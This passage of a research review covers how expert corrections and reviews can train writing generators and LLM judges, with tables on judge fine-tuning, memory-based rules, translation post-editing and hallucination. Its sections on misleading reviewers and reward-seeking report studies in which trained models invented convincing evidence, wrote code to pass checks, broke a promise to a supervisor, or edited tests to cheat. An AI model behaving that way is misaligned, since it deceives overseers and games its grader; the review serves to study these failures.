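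Complete examples of the expert's grading worked less well when every task used the same five examples. Judges with these examples often agreed closely with the expert at first, but the generator over-optimized against them sooner than against rubrics. Giving the judge two graded examples for each story topic recovered about 35% and required around 5,000 reviews. The same approach did not improve results on plans.

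### Fine-tuning the judge on comments

Fine-tuning the judge worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's whole review, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score itself. They repeated this at fixed intervals with reviews of the latest drafts.

| Task and amount of data | Reviews before training | Reviews added per round | Generator steps per round | Gap recovered |
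|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, most data | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, medium | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, least data | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, more data | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, less data | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

The story generator closed the full gap with a third of the reviews needed when the expert grades every attempt, and about 80% of it with as few as a twentieth. The plan generator closed the full gap with a tenth. The two smaller story runs fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which better settings might have prevented.

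The first batch has to be large because fine-tuning on a few reviews reduced the story judge's agreement with the expert. Agreement improved only after the judge had trained on more reviews for several passes. This may be because the judge first has to learn to write in the expert's style, which disrupts its own way of reaching a score. The smallest starting batch in the table is 3,000 reviews, so a specialist with a few hundred stored comments can't expect these results and could more realistically start with rubrics.

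The evidence is also thin because Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Runs with identical data varied noticeably, although the differences between methods were larger. The gap between 8% and 80% is therefore convincing, but small differences between similar methods aren't.

### Comments without scores, and scores without comments

Ye and Benton tested whether the expert's comments or scores mattered more on stories. To train a judge without the expert's scores, they put the expert's comment in the judge's prompt and had the judge write its own review with a score. They discarded reviews that mentioned the comment, then trained the judge to produce the remaining reviews without seeing the comment. With 3,000 starting reviews, this judge recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as a judge that also had the expert's scores.

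The scores probably added little because the expert wrote each critique first and based the score on it. The judge could also already turn a critique into a score, and the generator's training depends only on how drafts for the same task compare. This result is promising for human reviewers, who often explain a fault without grading the text. But the expert model's comments were long and covered the whole story, while a specialist's note about one sentence gives much less information about the draft's overall quality.

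A judge trained only on scores did far worse, even with the most data. Its agreement with the expert improved sharply after each update, but the generator began over-optimizing against it again within 200 steps every time. Very different faults can lead to the same score, so the judge has to learn what was wrong from what low-scoring stories have in common. Some of those common features are incidental and stop predicting the expert's verdict once the generator changes its style.

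However, the judges trained on comments also wrote a critique before scoring, while the score-only judge produced a number directly. As with the earlier judges trained on corrections, writing a critique may itself improve the verdict. Ye and Benton didn't test a judge that writes critiques but learns only from scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the expert's comments.

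### Predicting whether a judge will last

A developer would like to know whether a judge is good enough before spending money on training. Ye and Benton used a measure called advantage correlation. For each task, the generator writes several drafts, which the expert and the judge both score. A draft's advantage $A$ is its score minus the average for that task. The measure is the correlation between the two sets of advantages, averaged over tasks:

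$$\rho = \operatorname{avg}_x\, \operatorname{corr}\bigl(A_{\text{expert}},\, A_{\text{judge}}\bigr).$$

For example, suppose the expert gives four drafts 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the judge gives them 4, 6, 5 and 9. The expert's advantages are −15, −5, 5 and 15, the judge's are −2, 0, −1 and 3, and the correlation is 0.84. The judge's different scale doesn't affect the correlation. Comparing drafts within each task also prevents a judge from looking better or worse because it favours certain topics.

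The measure is justified because reinforcement learning raises a draft's probability roughly in proportion to its advantage under the judge's scores. A small training step therefore changes the expert's average score in proportion to the average product of the judge's and expert's advantages. If that product is positive, training against the judge should improve the drafts by the expert's standard.

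In practice, the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive. The correlation did help to choose between similar judges, such as two sets of rubrics, and it fell faster when a judge was easier to over-optimize against. When Ye and Benton used the same reasoning to predict how the expert's score would change, the predictions were too optimistic, usually showing a rise even while the score was falling. They suggest this is partly because the calculation assumes small, smooth changes, while failures such as incoherence, invented details or excessive length can appear suddenly.

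Measuring the correlation reliably also takes roughly 1,000 expert scores. A developer with a human expert may do better to have the expert score 100 current drafts at regular intervals and stop training when the average score falls.

### Fresh corrections and stored ones

To find out whether reviews of newer drafts had improved the judge, Ye and Benton saved the story judge from each round and trained a new generator from scratch against each one. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally on drafts close to the original generator's. On drafts written after several hundred steps of training, the later judges agreed with the expert more than the earlier ones did. The generators trained against the second- and third-round judges recovered the full gap, but the one trained against the first-round judge, which had learned only from the original generator's drafts, did not.

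The later judges probably did better mainly because they had learned from the kinds of draft the generator produces after training. They had also trained on more reviews in total, which could explain some of their advantage, but if that were the main reason, they should also have been better on the original generator's drafts. The results on plans are less clear, because further rounds of fine-tuning often did little to improve the judge's agreement with the expert.

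In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared fresh and old feedback. Their generator was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a judge built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated people choosing between two answers. The basic method used only choices between the original generator's answers. A second method used the same training rules but periodically collected choices between the current generator's answers, and it performed much better with the same number of choices.

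Asghari and colleagues' best method updated the judge and the generator after every 64 choices. It also selected which answers to compare. The generator wrote 16 answers to each prompt, 100 small variants of the judge predicted the preferred answer in each pair, and the system requested a choice for the pair on which their predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the basic method with 200,000. They project a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency at a million choices, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

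Ye and Benton also tried choosing for review the drafts on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method beat random selection. They tested judges with only a few examples or a rubric in the prompt, where random variation between prompts mattered more than how the drafts were chosen. Careful selection may be more useful when thousands of verdicts are used for fine-tuning.

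Stored corrections can train the first judge, but these experiments suggest that an expert should save some time to correct drafts the generator writes during training.

### When the reviewer misses the error

Fresh comments help only if the expert notices the errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could make errors harder for people to spot. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and how it scores on the automatic measure used in training. A generator that learns to exploit weaknesses in the automatic score may exploit the same weaknesses in people.

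In the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a judge built for this task or a general judge of chatbot answers. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder 7B was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people checked programs. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to assess each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to assess each program.

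| Training score | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judge | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general judge | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but still contained errors. The evaluators put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

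The reading results have a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that training had cut off the passages after about 480 tokens, although the average passage had about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. The judge received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

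They reran the version with the general judge, giving both models the full passages, switching to Llama 3.1 and having the generator reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the judge's score, so there was no sign of over-optimization. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the judge's information was deliberate, because human evaluators can't check long documents in a few minutes either.

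Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they only inspected the programming experiment, where training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original figures therefore can't show how often ordinary training makes a model more misleading. They are better evidence of what can happen when neither the generator nor the judge has the source material, which is a risk with stored corrections. A judge given a clinical note without the transcript can reward only what sounds plausible, and a hurried doctor may then approve the same plausible errors.

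In that situation, more comments could make the problem worse. Each time the expert approved a convincing fabrication, the updated judge would learn to reward it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this kind of failure, because their gold judge's verdict was correct by definition.

Wen and colleagues also trained generators directly on correctness, and those models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. Experts can't supply a standard of correctness for a whole essay or research plan, but a developer could check its quotations and figures against the sources and include the results in the training score. Experts could also review a small random sample without a time limit, to estimate how many errors the usual reviews miss.

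### When the generator tracks the grader

A generator can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, regardless of what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

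Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or of its company's leaders. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences, so any difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

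They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did.

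The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style when averaged over 14 programming evaluations, though it was strong in some and uncertain in others. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the documents about the grader shifted the original model's style by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86.

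The o3 results come from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change a model in ways the researchers didn't intend, although they ruled out several other explanations for the trend. None of the experiments used a judge trained on expert comments, so they don't show that such a judge would produce the same effect.

If the generator learned to satisfy the judge rather than to write good summaries, new comments would correct the judge without necessarily changing the generator's underlying strategy. In the hedging example, the specialist would object to too many cautious words, the updated judge would mark them down, and the generator would stop adding them. A generator that had learned to write good summaries would make the same change. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training data may not distinguish between the two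 either, because a model that correctly predicts its grader earns just as much reward.

The difference matters most where the generator works without a grader or the grader is easy to fool. A developer could have the expert compare drafts from ordinary use with training drafts for similar tasks. If the ordinary drafts are clearly worse, the generator may have learned to behave differently when it expects a score, though harder requests could also explain the gap. If the drafts are equally good, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may expect to be graded in both settings.

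## Using stored corrections without retraining the model

Most of the methods so far change a model's weights. A developer can instead keep the corrections in a store, look up the relevant ones for each new task, and put them in the model's prompt. A correction can then affect the next draft, and one store can serve a generator, a critic and a judge. But each correction helps only if the system retrieves it when it is relevant.

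### From a correction to a prompt

Suppose the specialist has just corrected the stroke sentence. A system of this kind would go through five steps:

1. **Extract a rule.** A language model reads the draft, comment and revision and writes "State the outcome that was measured."
2. **Store the case.** The system saves the full correction record and links it to the rule.
3. **Retrieve both.** A week later someone requests a summary of a trial in which a drug raised bone density. The system finds the stroke record and adds the rule and the case to the prompt, which should discourage the generator from writing that the drug "prevents fractures".
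4. **Resolve conflicts.** Another reviewer's rule is "Say what the result means for patients." A person or a model merges the two: "State the measured outcome first, and call any unmeasured benefit a possibility."
5. **Delete what is outdated.** If a later trial of the same drug does measure strokes, the stored sentence "strokes were not measured" could mislead the generator. The system removes the case and keeps the rule.

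Some corrections, such as a request to shorten one summary to fit a slide, shouldn't be stored. The memory system for AI agents described in *MindMemOS* (2026) leaves out corrections that matter only for the current task.

Retrieval usually works by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how similar two lists are. Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, stored corrected answers to factual questions, each with its question $q_i$ and a supporting passage $c_i$. For a new question $q$, they ranked the stored items by

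$$S_i = \lambda\,\operatorname{sim}(q, q_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\operatorname{sim}(q, c_i),$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. To apply this to the bone-density task, suppose the stroke record has a similarity of 0.9 for the request and 0.3 for the source material, so it scores 0.6. A correction to a leaflet about diet and bone health might have 0.2 and 0.8, and score 0.5. Matching on source material alone would retrieve the leaflet, which contains nothing about overclaiming. In one of Bang and colleagues' tests, a system that matched questions only to passages barely improved after the corrections arrived, while one that matched questions to questions gained 21 points.

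### Inferring preferences from edits

When reviewers edit without commenting, the system has to infer the rule behind their edits. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a method that uses GPT-4 to do this. For each new document, CIPHER retrieves the preferences it inferred for the five most similar past documents and combines them into one description, such as "bullet points, concise". GPT-4 writes a draft that fits the description, and the user edits it. If the edit is large, GPT-4 writes a new preference that would explain it. If the edit is very small, CIPHER stores the preference it just used.

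GPT-4 also played the user, and the tasks were the ones with hidden style preferences that Misra and colleagues later adapted for fine-tuning. The table gives the total edit cost in tokens over 200 documents and the number of tokens the system processed, both averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries: edit cost | Summaries: tokens used | Emails: edit cost | Emails: tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
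| No learning | 48,269 | 150,000 | 31,103 | 165,000 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 889,000 | 26,852 | 863,000 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 800,000 | 32,405 | 1,212,000 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 300,000 | 10,058 | 209,000 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 167,000 | 1,851 | 162,000 |

CIPHER reduced the editing that summaries needed by just under a third. With a different retrieval model, it reduced the editing that emails needed by 73%. Applying one preference to every document produced worse summaries than no learning at all, presumably because a rule that suits encyclopedia articles works badly for a children's news story.

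On summaries, CIPHER closed only 37% of the gap between no learning and the true preference (last row). Its inferred preference matched the correct list better than the other lists 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This measure is rough, since *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) found that it correlates only weakly with edit cost.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues also had seven people compare 15 pairs of summaries. In 73% of the pairs, the majority favoured CIPHER's summary over one from the version with past edits in the prompt. Three people then edited a mixture of summaries to fit a preference they had been given rather than their own taste. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference.

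In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested two simpler versions of the idea, one that put the last five edits in the prompt and one that kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both beat the unpersonalized system after a single edit. With 30 people, who each revised ten summaries for children or busy managers, the version with past edits showed no significant improvement. The running list showed a significant improvement, but only eight people used it, and they mostly cut sentences without rephrasing anything. The researchers suspect fatigue and conclude that neither version was worth its cost.

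Their study was small, left out retrieval, and excluded more than half of the people who finished, so it doesn't show that CIPHER would fail with real users. But GPT-4o's edits in the study were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which explains why simulated users make the problem look easy. The system also wrote rules that it couldn't act on. It correctly inferred that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it hadn't recorded the lengths, and later summaries were no shorter. A written comment such as "keep it under 80 words" would have told it what length to aim for.

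### Rules from written comments

Databricks, a company that sells data and AI software, has built products on such comments. Its *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* presents a case study of an assistant that answers questions about the company's documentation. In one example, the assistant recommends a date function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, which its users prefer. An expert replies that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL. The assistant should apply this comment to later database questions but not to a question about drawing charts. It has to apply the comment both when it searches the documentation and when it writes the answer.

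Storing 32 comments raised the share of expert expectations that the assistant met on unseen questions from 11.7% to nearly 80%. Its coverage of the factual reference answers also rose by 12 percentage points. Language models scored the answers. The company's researchers wrote the comments from a fixed list of expectations and then tested the assistant against the same list, so the test shows that the assistant can apply a known rule to a new question. Experts who comment freely would be less consistent, and their comments would cover less of what they want.

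In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), the model manages its stored lessons itself. After each critique, it writes a general lesson to a new text file, or edits an existing file if the lesson overlaps with it or contradicts it. Before the next task, it lists the file names and opens those that look relevant. After 12 writing tasks of several kinds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had eight files. On the last task of each kind it scored 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the same model without feedback. Another Claude model with a private scoring guide wrote the critiques and also gave the final scores.

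### MemAlign: rules and cases for a judge

An LLM judge can use stored corrections too. Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a system that stores general guidelines separately from individual cases. When the judge scores a new text, its prompt contains all the guidelines but only the most similar cases. Experts can delete or overwrite a past record, and the system then updates the memory.

The company's most detailed test is in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, by Nosov, Martinović and colleagues. Genie Code is a Databricks product that writes data-analysis notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). Nine judges each scored one aspect of a notebook from 1 to 3. Human experts scored 50 notebooks on the same scale and gave short reasons. The table shows the three aspects with the largest average gap between the judges' scores and the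 experts' scores.

| Aspect | Before | With MemAlign | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 0.680 | 0.180 | 74% |
| Using the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 | 78% |
| Filling in missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | 89% |

Only these three of the nine judges improved significantly. The fourth-worst judge, which scored how well the notebook explored its data, got slightly worse, though this could be chance. The experts also disagreed with each other most about data exploration.

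The researchers divided the 50 notebooks into four groups, and the judge that scored each group had learned only from the other three. But the same pool of experts supplied both the training and test scores, so the judges may have learned these experts' preferences along with the task. The samples are also small. Experts could mark an aspect as not applicable, and the figures for missing data are consistent with a sample of 19 or 38 notebooks.

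Nosov and colleagues found that the stored cases helped, although they had expected otherwise because 50 notebooks can hardly cover so broad a field. When they repeated the test with guidelines alone, the judge of missing data no longer improved at all, and the average error of a judge that had been almost perfect rose from 0.062 to 0.396. A rule such as "penalize missing steps" presumably needs an example to show how severe the penalty should be. For the stroke record, this means keeping the specialist's 3 and 8 alongside the rule.

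Databricks also compared MemAlign with programs that automatically search for a better prompt. Each method learned from up to 50 examples and was tested on the rest of each dataset. MemAlign did better at judging whether answers were correct and about equally well on the other criteria. It took around 40 seconds to learn and cost around $0.03, while the other programs took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. With five examples or fewer, the judge learned slightly more from written feedback than from scores alone, but the difference shrank with more examples. In its documentation, *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, Databricks asks for at least ten reviewed examples and recommends 50 to 100, of which at least 30% should be poor work.

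### The revision as a reference answer

A judge can also compare new drafts directly with the expert's revision. For example, a developer might switch to a newer generator and ask it for the same trial summary. With the specialist's sentence in its prompt as a reference answer, the judge can determine whether the trial measured strokes, which it can't do from the new draft alone.

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether references written by GPT-4o helped 11 open models pick the answer that people preferred. Average accuracy was 79.1% with a reference and 73.7% with a similar prompt without one. The instructions mattered a great deal, since an older prompt that supplied the same references with less guidance reached only 74.0%. Weak judges gained most. Llama 3 8B rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B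 rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

Expert revisions might give strong judges the better references they need. The researchers took 23 difficult items that GPT-4o had misjudged using its own references. One of the researchers, an expert in language technology, corrected those references without seeing the answers being compared. GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set of 319 items rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more correct verdicts. That result is biased upwards because GPT-4o had already got the corrected items wrong, so its accuracy on them could hardly fall. The other three judges are a fairer test because the items were not chosen for those judges' mistakes. They gained 1.8 or 1.9 points each.

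References can also guide training. Shi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B judge its own answers and trained it on the resulting preference pairs. The trained model scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval when it had judged with references and 67.5 when it had judged without them. Using a separately trained reward model instead gave a score of 73.9. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references for all 60,000 tasks, more than any expert could supply.

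A revision serves as a reference only for the task it was written for, so it is mainly useful for retesting old tasks. It also has to be good, because Llama 3.1 70B judged almost no better with references from a weak 7-billion-parameter model than with none. A revision that fixes only the worst fault could be just as unhelpful. Shi and colleagues also prompt the judge to mark down material that isn't in the reference, so a new summary that correctly added the trial's side effects might lose marks because the specialist hadn't mentioned them.

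### Prompts compared with fine-tuning

Only Bang and colleagues compared stored corrections with fine-tuning on the same corrections. Both systems used Llama 3 8B and searched Wikipedia to answer questions from three benchmarks. Before the corrections, both scored about 52.5 on average. Putting the corrections in the prompt raised the average by 9.7 points, and fine-tuning on them raised it by 4.8. Shortening the training to get a faster update made the fine-tuned system worse.

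The test suits a lookup system unusually well. GPT-4 played the expert by rewording each test question and answering it from the evidence, so the store already held an answer to almost exactly the question being tested. By contrast, the specialist's correction about strokes only suggests how to approach the request about bone density. The fine-tuned system also made just one pass through its data.

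Performance fell gradually as more of the stored corrections were wrong. On one benchmark, the score dropped from 49.2 to 48.7 when a quarter of the stored answers were wrong, and to 44.1 when half were. Storing both a right and a wrong answer to the same question gave 43.9. Putting the right answer inside a long explanation gave the lowest score, 34.7, which suggests that storing experts' comments unedited could hurt performance.

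Two comparisons that don't involve corrections suggest that the amount of data matters:

- In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), four examples in the prompt gave 77.7% accuracy and ordinary fine-tuning on them gave 68.1%. With 32 examples the figures were 89.6% and 90.5%.
- In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. Performance fell sharply once the prompt held more than 900 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

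Thousands of expert reviews also helped Ye and Benton's judges more as fine-tuning data than as rubrics in a prompt. The results of Misra and colleagues can't be compared with CIPHER's because the models, the simulated users and the number of edits all differed.

Updating a store of corrections takes little compute, but using it lengthens every prompt. CIPHER used twice as many tokens as a baseline without learning on summaries, and about a quarter more on emails. MemAlign adds up to a second to each verdict. Fine-tuning takes more compute at the start but keeps prompts short, so it suits one heavily used model better than separate versions for every user. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model can invalidate the safety testing it passed before release.

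**Inspection and removal.** The specialist can read a stored rule, such as "State the outcome that was measured", and correct it if it is wrong. Nobody can read a rule in a fine-tuned model's weights, and the surest way to remove one record's influence is to retrain without it. Deleting a case from a store also takes care, because rules drawn from it can remain. Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* warns that even a general rule can still reveal confidential facts. A hospital that deletes a patient's record therefore needs the link from step 2 to find every rule based on it.

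**Growth.** The same Databricks researchers gave an assistant that answers questions about business data logs of users' conversations, which a language model had filtered for helpfulness. After 62 records, its test score had risen from 2.5% to over 50%, compared with 33% for instructions that experts had written by hand. But the researchers also saw assistants retrieve their own earlier mistakes and repeat them with more confidence. Larger stores bring duplicates, outdated entries and useful records that the assistant never searches for. Gallego expects choosing files by name to stop working well once there are thousands of them.

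A developer can include the first few dozen stored corrections in prompts while collecting more for fine-tuning, which needs the same records. After fine-tuning, the store is still useful for corrections that arrive before the next training run.

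## Conditions under which corrections improve later output

A correction can improve later drafts only if the model would otherwise repeat that kind of error. For example, a specialist's comment that a trial measured blood pressure rather than strokes helps if more of the later trials measure blood pressure or bone density instead of the illness itself, but not if they all count strokes. In the experiments so far, the gains also depended on whether the edits were complete, the prompts were hard, and the reviewed drafts came from the current model.

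### Errors that recur

Machine translation has the longest record of learning from corrections. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2014 system that trained directly on translators' edits, and *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017) cites attempts as early as 2004.

Karimova and colleagues ran a controlled test in which 29 translation students corrected English-to-German machine translations of patent titles and abstracts. One system took a training step on each corrected sentence before translating the next, while a second system stayed unchanged for comparison. Both systems translated every document, and different students corrected the two versions so that nobody could work from memory.

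| Measure | Fixed system | Change with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per 100 words | 35.5 | −5.0 |
| Keystrokes and clicks per sentence | 73.2 | −12.1 |
| Students' rating of the draft, out of 100 | 44.2 | +6.1 |
| Draft's overlap with the published translation (BLEU) | 20.8 | +1.8 |
| Corrected text's overlap with the published translation (BLEU) | 22.8 | +1.1 |

The last change could be due to chance, so the adaptive system clearly improved the drafts but did not clearly improve the finished translations. Editing time fell by only about 4%, which could also be due to chance. A smaller study with experienced professionals, *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues, 2019), also found that an adaptive system reduced editing effort and improved translation quality.

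The patent test was favourable to adaptation because the researchers grouped documents by shared vocabulary. Each session covered three to five similar patents, about 500 words in total, so a term corrected in the first abstract was likely to appear in the second. The researchers did not test sessions of dissimilar patents, where the gain should be smaller.

Average scores can't separate the two cases. Simianer, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Measuring Immediate Adaptation Performance for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that users notice when a system repeats a mistake they have already corrected, while the usual scores don't take this into account. *Non-Parametric Online Learning from Human Feedback for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) uses a measure from their work that does:

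$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j |H_j \cap W_{i,j}|}{\sum_j |W_{i,j}|}.$$

Here $H_j$ is the set of words in the machine's translation of sentence $j$, and $W_{i,j}$ is the set of words in the corrected version that had appeared exactly $i$ times in earlier corrections. Suppose 200 words appear in the corrections for the second time. If a fixed system produces 120 of them and an adaptive one produces 150, then $R_1$, the share produced, rises from 60% to 75%. $R_0$ covers words that no earlier correction contained. If it stays the same, the system has learned the corrected words and nothing more general.

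For expert prose, a developer would count how often each kind of fault recurs, instead of each word. Nearly all the edits in LAMP fitted the writers' seven categories, so the same kinds of stylistic fault recur, but errors about a single fact, such as the dose in one patient's note, mostly don't recur.

Corrections also seem to help more when the model already knows the field. In a simulation with medical texts, *Online Learning for Neural Machine Translation Post-editing* (2017) compared a general translation system with one that had already trained on medical material. The medically trained system learned faster from the corrections and improved more.

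### Marking errors instead of fixing them

When expert hours are limited, a quicker kind of correction yields more records. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, compared full corrections with marking, in which reviewers only clicked on the wrong words. Ten people, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on machine translations of TED talks from English to German. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

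A marked sentence has no revision to imitate, so the researchers trained on the draft itself. With $\hat y_t$ as the draft's word at position $t$, training maximizes

$$\sum_t \delta_t \log \pi(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t}),$$

where $\delta_t$ is 0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one. If the specialist marked "proved" and "strokes", those words would become less probable and the rest of the sentence more probable. SALT treats deleted words in a similar way, but it also has the reviewer's replacements to learn from.

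Training on about 1,000 sentences with either corrections or error markings raised BLEU from 23.9 to 24.6. Training on a fifth of the corrections, which took about as long to produce as all the markings, raised it to 24.1. Kreutzer and colleagues estimate that markings become the better use of time after about five and a half hours of annotation.

These gains are small, and part of them did not depend on the reviewers. Training on randomly marked words still raised METEOR, another automatic score, from 42.7 to 43.5. Human markings raised it to 44.2 and full corrections to 44.7. Three raters also compared the trained models' translations with the original system's. They preferred the model trained on markings in 43.0% of cases and the original in 36.4%. For the model trained on corrections, the figures were 49.1% and 34.7%. The sample was only 120 translations, so neither lead is reliable.

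On similar drafts, reviewers left 26% of sentences untouched when they were marking but only 0.3% when they were correcting, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked. People apparently find something to rewrite when they can edit the text. A developer who uses edit distance to measure quality would count all of those changes as errors.

Reviewers were less consistent when they marked errors than when they corrected them. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used for the soft prompts, was 0.20 for marking sentences and 0.54 for correcting them. Marks also can't show omissions, which are among the errors that matter most in a clinical note. The instructions in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) tell annotators to mark any word that belongs elsewhere in the sentence, but this doesn't give them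 a way to mark a missing word.

The fivefold time saving from marking errors instead of typing corrections probably won't carry over to long documents. A sentence takes seconds to read, so most of the time spent correcting it goes to typing. If a doctor spends three of five minutes reading a note and checking it against the record, even instant marking would save only two minutes. Marking suits repeated wording faults in short texts. A specialist who has already spent the time to find a factual error should write down the right answer.

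### Facts that the generator doesn't know

When a reviewer's correction supplies the right answer, training on it may teach the generator to state facts it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with short factual questions that the model had to answer from memory.

The researchers first sorted the facts by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already supply them. The model answered each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and a fact counted as unknown if none of the answers was right. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

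The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. With 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

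Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. When half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. The measured accuracy for such a set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where an obscure town is can make the model more likely to misname a company's founder.

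*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two findings that suggest how this happens. Models tend to answer unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar examples in their training data. After learning a new fact, a model also becomes more likely to produce the words of the answer, even in unrelated contexts. If a doctor corrects a clinical note by adding a drug, a model trained on that correction could then include the drug in another patient's note.

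Gekhman and colleagues tested three remedies. Stopping training early and removing the unknown facts each avoided most of the damage. The third remedy was to replace the answer to each unknown question with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, and that accuracy held up after 50 passes. But it also declined some questions it could have answered. It answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the ordinary model at its best point.

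The experiment used one model and short answers, and it did not include preference training. It also concerned general knowledge, while many of the unsupported facts that clinicians add are about one patient and appear in no training data. But the remedies are easy to adapt to clinicians' revisions. If the fact comes from a document, the developer can add that document to the generator's input. If it comes from the doctor's memory, the developer can replace it with a placeholder in the training copy of the revision, such as "[confirm current dose]" for a dose, so that the generator learns to flag the missing fact.

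Training only on facts that the model always got right gave an accuracy of 40.5%, while training only on facts that it sometimes got right gave 43.6%. This result is a reason not to remove every difficult fact. Correcting occasional mistakes may therefore be more useful than confirming what the generator reliably knows.

### Experts, users and reviewers without the source

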